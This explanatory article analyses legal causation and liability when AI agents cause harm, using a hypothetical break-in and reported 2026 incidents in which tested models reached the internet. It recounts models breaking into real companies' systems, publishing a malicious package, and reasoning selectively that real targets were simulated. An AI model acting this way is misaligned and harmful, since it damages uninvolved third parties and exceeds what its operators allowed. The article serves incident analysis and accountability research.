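# Who is to blame when an AI agent causes harm: dividing responsibility among model, developer and evaluator

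## What can go wrong with an agent, and how the law tests causes

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. People give agents open-ended goals and check on them only occasionally. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months and leaves it to work out how. When an agent damages a computer system or takes data it had no right to, the loss seldom results from a single mistake. One company trained the model, another may have written the instructions, someone configured the network, and someone else should have been monitoring the agent. Assigning blame means separating those contributions and then determining which of them create legal liability.

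In a hypothetical case, a developer, the organisation that trained a model, wants to know how well the model can break into computers. It hires an evaluator, the organisation that builds or runs the test. (Some developers test their own models, and sometimes a public body runs the test.) The evaluator sets up a small network with one deliberately weak machine on it. The agent is instructed to break into that machine and told that the network has no internet connection.

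That last part is false, because a week earlier an engineer opened the network's gateway to download some software and forgot to close it. The target machine has also failed to start, so the agent searches more widely and finds a server with a similar name that belongs to a dental supplier. It gets in with an old password. On the way to the customer database, it comes across real invoices and a real postal address, and it writes in its working notes that the server may not be part of the exercise. It carries on anyway and wipes the database while copying it. Repairs cost the supplier $200,000.

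Seven things shaped that outcome, and no party controlled all of them. The harness in the table is the software, prompts, tools and permissions that turn a model into an agent. Safeguards are classifiers and monitors outside the model that block or flag dangerous actions.

| What shaped the outcome | Who controlled it | Its state on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training | Developer | The model tended to finish a task despite warning signs |
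| Harness | Evaluator | Free use of a command line, with no approval step |
| Prompt (part of the harness) | Evaluator | Told the agent it was offline |
| Network | Evaluator | Gateway open |
| Safeguards | Developer | Off for the test |
| Monitoring | Evaluator | Logs unread until morning |
| Security of the server | Dental supplier | Old password still worked |

Here the evaluator is also the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and chooses its permissions. In ordinary business use, the operator is more likely to be a customer of the developer.

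Most of what went wrong was misalignment, misconfiguration or operator error. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developer or operator intended, for example by continuing a task despite likely harm. Misconfiguration is an environment, permission or prompt set up differently from what those responsible intended or believed, such as an open network that everyone thinks is closed. Operator error is a careless choice or omission by the person using or supervising the agent, such as leaving the logs unread all night.

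These overlap because one is a trait of a model, one is a state of some equipment, and one is human conduct. The open gateway was a misconfiguration and forgetting to close it was an operator error, so the same lapse counts as both. A misconfiguration can also arise without anyone being careless, for instance if a hosting company changes a default setting overnight.

Misalignment is harder to isolate, since the agent was acting on a false statement. If an agent attacks a server while its instructions and everything it sees point to a sealed exercise, it is doing what its operator asked. The case for misalignment in the example rests on the agent's working notes, which show that it recorded a doubt and went on. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because the prompt gave the agent a reason to treat the invoices as made up for the exercise. To tell how much the model's disposition and the prompt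 each contributed, one would need to know what the same model does when the prompt is true.

### Cause, fault and liability

An engineer who asks what caused the break-in wants to know what to change, and can reasonably cite every entry in the table. Whether anybody was at fault depends on whether they took less care than they should have. Who must pay is a third question, and the answers to the three differ more often than one might expect.

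A defendant can be negligent without having caused the harm, as in the Massachusetts medical case *Doull v. Foster* (Kafker, 2021). Laura Doull died in 2015 of a disease caused by blood clots in the lungs. A jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose the clots in 2011 and that the supervising doctor had also been negligent, but that neither lapse had caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already months old by then and that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. The defendants owed nothing, and the state's highest court upheld the result.

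A party can also be liable without being at fault. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* gives the example of an English hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool injures a patient, the trust must compensate the patient even if the defect was the developer's fault, because the trust cannot delegate its duty to treat patients safely. It may then try to recover some of the money from the developer.

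A model can cause harm, but it cannot be liable for it. Only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe duties or pay damages, and AI agents are not legal persons in most jurisdictions, according to Solicitors Journal. Even if the model is correctly identified as the cause, any liability therefore falls on a person or a company. Courts have also looked to the people behind simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had made trades at about 250 times the market price with no human involved in the individual trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what one side had known about the mistake, and the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program.

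In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense, though Kolt borrows ideas from agency law to analyse AI systems. AI agents do not fit the law of employment either. An employer is liable for a careless employee's actions because the employee is personally liable to the victim, but an AI system is not liable to anyone, so there is no liability for the employer to take over. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports this reasoning from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the industry-led group behind the July 2026 legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that courts have widely cited the group's earlier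 statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

So in a negligence claim the dental supplier has to show that some human organisation was careless in how it trained, tested, set up or supervised the model. Showing that the model was misaligned does not prove this by itself. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, courts should let the victim put the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did badly. Breaking into a stranger's server would seem to qualify. The proposal would extend an existing product liability rule to negligence, and a victim cannot count on it today.

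### The steps of a negligence claim

Contracts will often settle who pays whom among the companies involved. The dental supplier has no contract with any of them, so it must rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, and mainly on negligence. Some doubt that negligence is adequate. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that scholars frequently reject tort liability for developers and deployers over what AI does because they assume AI is uniquely disruptive. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis of liability for general-purpose models, and the UK Taskforce likewise concludes that existing principles are mostly adequate.

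The fullest American text on tort law is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the rules it finds in court decisions. It is not a statute, and state courts accept or reject it piece by piece. A plaintiff must establish every element of a claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which Lawfare explains as a likelihood of more than 50 percent. Lawyers count four elements, or five if they split causation in two, which is more helpful.

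The first requirement is that the defendant owed the victim a duty of reasonable care. People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe this duty. The requirement is a problem for the supplier, because lost records and staff overtime look more like economic loss than physical damage, and American courts are much less willing to impose a duty for economic loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

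Then the defendant must have breached the duty by taking too little care. This looks easy to show against the evaluator, which ran an attacking agent without checking the gateway. The claim against the developer depends on what it knew about how the model tended to behave and what a careful company would have done about it. Solicitors Journal raises the still unsettled question of what reasonable care can mean for a system whose behaviour the person deploying it cannot really predict.

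Causation has two parts. The breach must have been a but-for cause, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The harm must also fall within the scope of liability, the legal limit on which consequences a wrongdoer is liable for. Older cases call this limit proximate cause, and English lawyers usually call it remoteness. Under the *Restatement*, the scope covers harms that come from the risks that made the conduct careless. Evaluators close gateways to keep agents from reaching other people's computers, so the supplier's loss is within the scope. If the incident also led the evaluator to cancel its staff party, the caterer's lost booking would have the same but-for cause but fall outside the scope, because evaluators don't close gateways to protect caterers.

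According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts also describe a proximate cause as direct, not remote, not a coincidence, or foreseeable, often as if these terms meant the same thing, though the decided cases show that they do not. Kafker acknowledges that proximate cause depends on policy and pragmatic judgment, whereas but-for causation is meant to be a matter of fact.

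The last element is damage, here the $200,000.

English law is broadly similar. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models are in most circumstances less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses. It also reports that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. These points have opposite implications for the developer in the example, and the second seems closer to the dental supplier's case. A company that commissions a test of break-ins will struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable, though it might argue this about a break-in outside the test.

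### Why but-for causes are usually many

The but-for test is simple to state but easy to apply carelessly. *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) divides it into four steps. The first is to identify the injury, and the second is to identify the careless conduct. The third is to imagine that conduct corrected just enough to be careful, with nothing else changed. The fourth is to judge whether the injury would probably have been avoided.

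The test is easy to apply to the evaluator. If the evaluator had closed the gateway, the agent would have found nothing on the network, and the supplier would have kept its database. For the developer, the third move is harder. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so the right comparison is with the model that a careful developer would have supplied, rather than a perfectly safe one. The supplier has to show that this model would more likely than not have stopped at the invoices. The Taskforce accepts that an AI system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what would have happened otherwise, though it does not think this problem is peculiar to AI.

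If the supplier succeeds, the developer's training and the evaluator's gateway are both but-for causes. The plaintiffs in *Doull* had argued that where there are several possible causes, none of them can be *the* but-for cause, and that the jury therefore needed a looser test. Kafker called this a mistake. The test is whether the harm would have happened without this defendant's conduct, and any number of causes can meet it. According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, there will always be several, most of them of no interest to tort law. Here the but-for causes also include the old password, the target machine's failure to start and the dental supplier's decision to go online.

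This matters for agent incidents because each company involved can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without somebody else's lapse. That does not rule out its own lapse as a factual cause. Under a standard California jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

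### When two causes would each have been enough

The but-for test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the house would still have burned without one of them. Neither fire is then a but-for cause, so both people who set them escape liability, a result widely considered wrong. The same problem would arise if two agents, run by different companies, wiped the same server in the same second.

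The *Restatement (Second)* handled this with the substantial-factor test. If two forces were at work, each sufficient to cause the harm, and one was due to the defendant's negligence, a jury could find the negligence a "substantial factor" and so a cause. Robertson illustrates this with *Sanders v. American Body Armor* (1995). A policeman died of two bullet wounds, both fatal, received a split second apart, and a properly working vest would have stopped one of the bullets. The trial judge ruled that the faulty vest had made no difference. The appeal court rejected this reasoning, although the manufacturer won on other grounds.

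Courts then began to use the phrase in many kinds of cases with more than one cause, which led to confusion. Kafker argues that it can mislead jurors in two opposite ways. They may read "substantial" as requiring more than a but-for cause, or they may find that a defendant's carelessness was serious and never ask whether it made any difference. The *Restatement (Third)* drops the phrase. Its section 26 states the but-for test, and section 27 adds an exception for cases where several acts occur and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time. Each act then counts as a factual cause. Massachusetts now follows this approach, and its model instructions, *Premises Liability* (2024), give judges one version for a single cause, another for multiple causes and a supplement for the rare case of simultaneous sufficient causes.

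California, home to several of the largest AI developers, has kept the older "substantial factor" wording. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. When that sentence is included, the two approaches differ little in ordinary cases.

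It makes little difference if the other fire was nobody's fault. In *Anderson* (1920), the Minnesota case behind the example, a railway's fire merged with one of unknown origin, and Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as firmly endorsing *Anderson*. Timing does matter, because if one agent wipes the server at noon and another tries to wipe it at one o'clock, only the first agent's operator has caused the loss.

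The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), which explains why both fires count as causes. A condition *c* is a cause of a harm if it belongs to a set *S* of actual conditions that is sufficient for the harm, but would not be sufficient without *c*. For the first fire, *S* can be that fire together with dry timber and a wind. These are enough to burn down the house, but the timber and wind alone are not. The second fire is outside *S*, so its presence does not change this result. The same reasoning shows that the second fire is also a cause. When there is only one fire, NESS and the but-for test give the same answer.

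The *Restatement*'s commentary on section 27 uses a similar idea, which it calls causal sets, and Robertson thinks it counts too many things as causes. Suppose eight people carelessly lean on a parked car at the edge of a mountain road. Seven of them each supply 33 percent of the force needed to push it over, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1 percent. Harriet and any three of the others together supply exactly 100 percent, so her push is necessary in that set. On this approach Harriet has caused the car's fall, which Robertson considers absurd. He also found no judicial decision that used the approach. Harriet would not be liable under either view, because the *Restatement* excludes trivial contributions at the next stage, when it considers the scope of liability. Kafker treats causal sets as an aid to thinking that does not change the but-for standard.

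Omissions are more troublesome, and they are common with agents, since most failures of safeguards and monitoring are failures to act. Robertson discusses a 1928 Alabama case, *Saunders System v. Adams*, in which a company hired out a car with no brakes. The driver, who did not know this, hit the plaintiff without ever pressing the brake pedal. The court cleared the hire company because working brakes would not have helped when nobody used them. The same reasoning would have cleared the driver, since pressing the pedal would not have stopped a car with no brakes.

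In the evaluator's network, the developer had switched off the classifier that would have raised an alarm, and the evaluator had nobody on duty to hear one. Each party can argue that its own omission changed nothing, given the other's. The tort scholar William Prosser thought *Saunders* badly wrong and suggested holding each party liable for destroying the victim's claim against the other, but Robertson finds little support for this among academics and even less among judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts usually impose no liability when either omission alone would have been enough to cause the harm, even if both people had a duty to act. The supplier in the example avoids this problem because the open gateway is a cause in its own right, but a victim whose whole case rests on missing safeguards and missing supervision may be left with no claim against either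 party.

English law keeps the but-for test as the general rule but loosens it in another way, through the doctrine of material contribution to damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, the doctrine applies where several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was either necessary or sufficient for it. The claimant then need only show that the defendant's breach materially contributed to the harm. English courts have used the doctrine in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. Mills & Reeve report that the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally, and that the Taskforce sees no reason why it could not apply to harm from AI. Courts have not yet applied it to a case involving an AI agent.

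### From several causes to one bill

A defendant who has caused harm may still avoid liability because of something that happened afterwards. An intervening act is an act or event that follows the defendant's conduct and helps produce the harm. A superseding cause is an intervening act that courts treat as ending the defendant's liability. Courts mostly don't treat a human act this way unless it was deliberate or reckless.

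If more than one party remains liable, the court applies comparative fault, assigning each party, including the victim, a percentage of responsibility. Joint and several liability then determines whom the victim can collect from. Under the common-law rule, as the New York judge Friedman put it, any one of several wrongdoers may be liable for the entire damages, however small their share of the fault. The victim can choose whom to pursue but cannot collect more than the total damages.

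Suppose a jury assigns 70 percent of the blame to the evaluator, 20 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the dental supplier for its old password. The supplier can then recover $180,000 of its $200,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, it may collect all of that from the developer, which must then seek $140,000 from the evaluator and bears the shortfall if the evaluator is bankrupt. Many American states have limited this rule. Where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, the supplier can collect just $40,000 from the developer and bears the shortfall itself if the evaluator is bankrupt. Developers of leading models tend to be far richer than the firms that test them, so a state's choice of rule can greatly affect how much the injured party recovers.

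English law has similar rules under different names. Contributory negligence reduces the damages of a claimant who was partly to blame. The Taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing of serious hazards that another route would avoid. Each wrongdoer responsible for the same damage is liable to the claimant for all of it, and the one who pays can seek a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

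## The Irregular evaluations: a test network left open to the internet

Events much like the dental supplier's case happened several times in the first half of 2026. The evaluator was Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv and formerly called Pattern Labs. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Before releasing a model, developers hire Irregular to find out how well the model can carry out a cyberattack.

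The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it can find. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes running at least thousands of simulations before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had instructions stating that they had no internet access, but they could reach the internet.

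### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within two days, Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. It reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

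The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the details. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

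In July, Anthropic considered the attack by Claude Opus 4.7 the most harmful. Irregular had invented a company for the scenario, and a real website had the same name. In four separate runs, the model failed to get the flag from its intended target, found the real company and attacked it, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before attacking the real company. It then downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account, and it stopped when the company's server no longer responded.

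Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its fictional environment that told a made-up company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for less than an hour, during which 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that routinely scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

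An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours, as configured. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model recognised that it could not finish and issued the command to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into a stranger's machine, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

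### The same environment at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case in which the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. OpenAI's model exploited a basic vulnerability in the real website, found credentials, and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

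This was probably the same website that Opus 4.7 attacked. Irregular writes that the name clash involved "a few of our customers" and that different models targeted the domain. Opus 4.7 also found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. If so, one choice of name exposed one company to break-ins by models from more than one developer. The company would need transcripts that it does not hold to work out which developer's model did which damage.

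Meta followed on August 5. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta's model gained internet access through a "misconfiguration" by Irregular and used a security vulnerability to breach an undisclosed organisation. Reports named the model as Muse Spark 1.1, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), also mentions changes to the victim's systems.

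Google followed in September, confirming that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May during an Irregular test, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). In one case the model got in by repeatedly guessing passwords (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*).

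Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular has since confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. She argues that one badly configured test environment is a problem of supplier management, whereas four companies losing control of four models would have been a matter of model capability. This is a fair correction to talk of separate breakouts, but the shared environment explains only why the opportunity kept recurring. It doesn't explain why models from four developers took it.

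### How three Claude models reacted to signs that their targets were real

The three July incidents can be roughly compared because each model had the same false information and encountered evidence against it.

Opus 4.7 wrote in each of its four runs that the site was real, but it never stopped attacking for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

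Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It later wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for secure connections), which were genuine. It also treated the system date of 2026 as proof that someone had staged the environment. When security scanners began installing the package, it described them as scripted actors.

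The research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Much later, it noticed that the machine it had broken into belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise. It then declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic pointed out in July that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight than the pattern, because the models were working on different scenarios and a company's name is much clearer evidence than an unfamiliar certificate. The research model had also installed its remote-control script before it stopped, so stopping limited the harm but did not prevent it. Still, the false sentence in the prompt clearly did not determine what a model would do once it saw contrary evidence. Anthropic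 later ran experiments on how much the models' own dispositions contributed, and revised its account of the cause.

### The contributing factors and who controlled them

The table draws mainly on the accounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular have published. No single intrusion involved every factor.

| Contributing factor | Who controlled it | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Open route to the internet | Irregular, which built the environments | All the incidents |
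| False statement that there was no internet access | Anthropic, for its own prompts | Anthropic's incidents; OpenAI's models had the same information |
| No stated limits on targets | Anthropic | Anthropic's incidents |
| Fictional company with a real website's name | Irregular | Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model |
| Target machine shut down after 24 hours | Irregular, as builder of the environment | The research model |
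| Abort command that did not work | Anthropic | The early Opus 4.6 |
| Safeguards off or reduced | Developer, in agreement with the evaluator | Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents |
| No effective live monitoring | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic's incidents |
| Weak passwords and other poor security | The victims | Most of the intrusions |
| Persistence despite warning signs | Developer, through training | Most clearly Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 |

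The models reached the internet in different ways. Opus 4.7's test machine had a direct connection. Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise, while the research model and the early Opus 4.6 went through other machines in the environment that were online. Trying to load a public website from the agent's own machine would have revealed the direct connection but might have missed the other routes. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario in each incident. This discrepancy matters because a mistake in one scenario is easier to excuse than a weakness across a whole set of tests.

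Anthropic's prompt falsely said that the model had no internet access, and it set no boundaries. Irregular correctly points out that the instructions for the name-clash scenario gave the internal addresses of the model's target, and that nobody told a model to go after the real domain. But giving an address does not rule out looking elsewhere. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. It now wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". That instruction would still apply if the network turned out to be open.

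The safeguards were off on purpose, because developers want to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. If so, their absence was a but-for cause of the attacks, though leaving them off was not necessarily careless. The lack of live monitoring is harder to defend, because a person or an automated monitor had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between first reaching the internet and publishing its package.

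Irregular replies that these cases were hard to spot because existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity in a hacking test, and because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first count, six runs out of 141,006, is about 1 in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1 percent of those transcripts would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six, so sampling transcripts afterwards was unlikely to work. But the rarity of the attacks is a poor excuse for missing the internet connection itself, which was presumably also there in runs where the model never used it. Traffic from a supposedly sealed network to a public address is a warning sign whatever the model is doing.

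Irregular also notes that the website with the clashing name lacked several common security practices, and concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. That is right about capabilities, since most leading models could have broken in, but wrong about behaviour, because a site's weak security doesn't affect whether a model should have attacked it. In a lawsuit, the weak security would matter mainly through comparative fault.

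### What the companies called the cause

In its July account, Anthropic attributed the open network to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it acknowledged that the line between the two is not sharp. It also said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem" culture. In a blameless postmortem, an engineering team looks for things to repair without deciding who was culpable. The statement therefore commits Anthropic to making repairs, but a victim's lawyer could not treat it as a straightforward admission of fault.

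OpenAI wrote of a misconfiguration in the testing environment, which places the error in Irregular's network and doesn't mention OpenAI's own part. Irregular attributed the choice of company name to "human oversight" and wrote that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". Its spokesperson described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and stressed that they involved no sophisticated cyber action. Martin (2026) reports the spokesperson's comments in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* and observes that this description fits badly with the lengths Mythos 5 went to on PyPI.

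Journalists also shifted the blame. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* described what Anthropic had called a shared misunderstanding as a setup error "at the partner's end". Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that the models had not escaped their environment. Calling the incident an "escape" makes the model the main actor, calling it a "misconfiguration" makes the evaluator the main actor, and calling it a "misunderstanding" implicates both Anthropic and the evaluator.

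Accounts differ on why the test environments had internet access. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source familiar with the matter who said the access was there to make the tests realistic. The source said the companies "hadn't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards, so each had its own expectations of how the tests would run. Anthropic says that neither company knew of the misconfiguration until July. Irregular's post partly fits both accounts. It calls the access unintentional, but it also defends controlled internet access as sometimes critical to a realistic test and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers.

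### Who should have checked

If nobody intended the internet connection, Irregular made the original mistake and both companies failed to catch it. If Irregular's engineers left the connection on for realism, the network was working as they intended, and the mistake was in what the companies told each other. Anthropic's false sentence then matters much more, because Anthropic described the network without checking with the people who built it.

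An honest mistake is no defence to negligence if a careful organisation would have found the truth, so calling the episode a misunderstanding leaves the question of fault open. Both companies may have been careless, each assuming that the other had checked, or one may have had good reason to rely on the other.

Irregular looks like the more obvious defendant because it built the environments, could inspect them directly, and sells expertise in this kind of work. For the same reasons, a developer can argue that it was entitled to trust its contractor. American tort law partly supports this argument, since a company that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's carelessness. But the company is still liable for its own carelessness, and courts make exceptions for some unusually dangerous work. It is an open question whether those exceptions would cover an attacking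 agent running without safeguards.

The case against Anthropic rests on its own conduct. It had agreed to run the models without safeguards, which it acknowledges is safe only if the environment contains the models. It therefore had a strong reason to verify the containment, or at least to ask for proof of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its big security effort earlier in the year had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Much less is public about the checks OpenAI, Meta and Google made, so we can't assume that all four developers were equally careless.

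Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It asks them to verify that the network is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge is solvable, state the scope in the prompt, and run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model leaves that scope. Two of these practices respond to the incidents, since the research model and the early Opus 4.6 both looked elsewhere after their targets became unreachable. Most of the practices look feasible. American courts generally do not accept later precautions as proof of earlier negligence, but they may accept them as evidence that a disputed precaution was feasible.

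The contracts between Irregular and its clients are not public, so it is unclear whether they required Irregular to certify that each network was sealed, gave the developer a right to inspect it, or required one side to cover the other's losses. Anthropic had to ask evaluators for these commitments in August, which may mean that its earlier agreements did not spell them all out. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends common technical, procedural and contractual controls for this kind of access. Irregular has promised a white paper on containment and safe testing, and OpenAI has said it will take part. Better contracts would make it clearer which company had to check that a network was sealed.

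### One evaluator, several developers

Irregular ran models from several developers in the same environment, many times each, so one fault had many more chances to cause harm than it would have had in a test network that a developer built for its own models. Each developer could review only its own transcripts, where the attacks were extremely rare. Only Irregular could see the pattern across clients, and by Anthropic's account it did not know of the misconfiguration until Anthropic found it.

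The earliest known intrusion dates from January, Anthropic's next from April and Google's from May. If anyone had caught the January case and closed the routes out of the environment, the later victims would probably have been spared. The missing review in January is therefore a plausible but-for cause of harm done months later by other companies' models. Anthropic would not necessarily be liable to those victims, because a court would first have to decide that it owed a duty to people endangered only by its competitors' models. Irregular's position is weaker because its own network was involved in every case.

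Disclosure was also uneven. Martin reports that on August 7 Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular later told the press that it had notified the relevant developers in late July, but Google's case became public only in September. An organisation that does not know whose model broke into its systems cannot easily bring a claim. Martin also asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had been in touch about possible computer misuse offences, and none of them answered.

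## Testing whether the model itself was a cause: Anthropic's replay experiments

In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mostly to the harness and to operations. On September 9, it said that the models had failed too, and it named two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing) and recklessness (continuing a task even when that could lead to harm). Anthropic still holds that the intrusions would not have happened on a sealed network, and it calls the configuration error their "proximate cause", in the everyday sense rather than the legal one.

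Anthropic changed its account because it came to trust the models' own explanations less. Claude writes out its reasoning between actions (its "chain of thought"), and in that text it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation during the incidents. In July, Anthropic took this reasoning at face value and concluded that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's words. But it reported no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

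Blame depends partly on whether the models were honestly mistaken. If they were, the main failures were the false prompt and the open network. If they would have attacked whatever the prompt said, a truthful prompt would not have prevented the attacks, and the developer's training matters much more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* leans towards the first view even after the September assessment. Like Constantin, it treats the incidents as a supplier problem, though it adds that Mythos 5 defended its false premise against contrary evidence. Rereading the transcripts could not settle which view was right, so Anthropic changed what the models saw and recorded what they did.

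### How a replay works

A replay experiment re-runs a model from a point in a recorded incident, with one thing changed, to see whether it still does the harmful act. For Mythos 5's malicious package, the researchers cut the recording at action 67 of nearly 1,900, just as the model was about to commit to its plan. They edited the last output it had seen, for example by adding certificate details that pointed to a real server, and let Mythos 5 continue for five turns. Another Claude model simulated the tools' replies, so nothing reached the internet. A language model then graded whether the harmful action had occurred. The researchers ran this repeatedly with both the edited and the original recording, and compared how often the harmful action occurred in each.

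The replay experiments needed many repetitions because a language model's output is partly random, so the same recording can lead to an attack on one run and a refusal on the next.

The procedure is close to Robertson's version of the but-for test. After a car crash, we have to imagine what would have happened if the driver had been careful. With an agent, we can run the corrected version, at least approximately. But a replay gives a rate over many runs, while a court has to decide about the one run that did the damage.

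### Evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed each tool output from the incident, without the surrounding history, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, about 1 percent of its actions. So it could read the evidence correctly, but mostly did not do so during the task.

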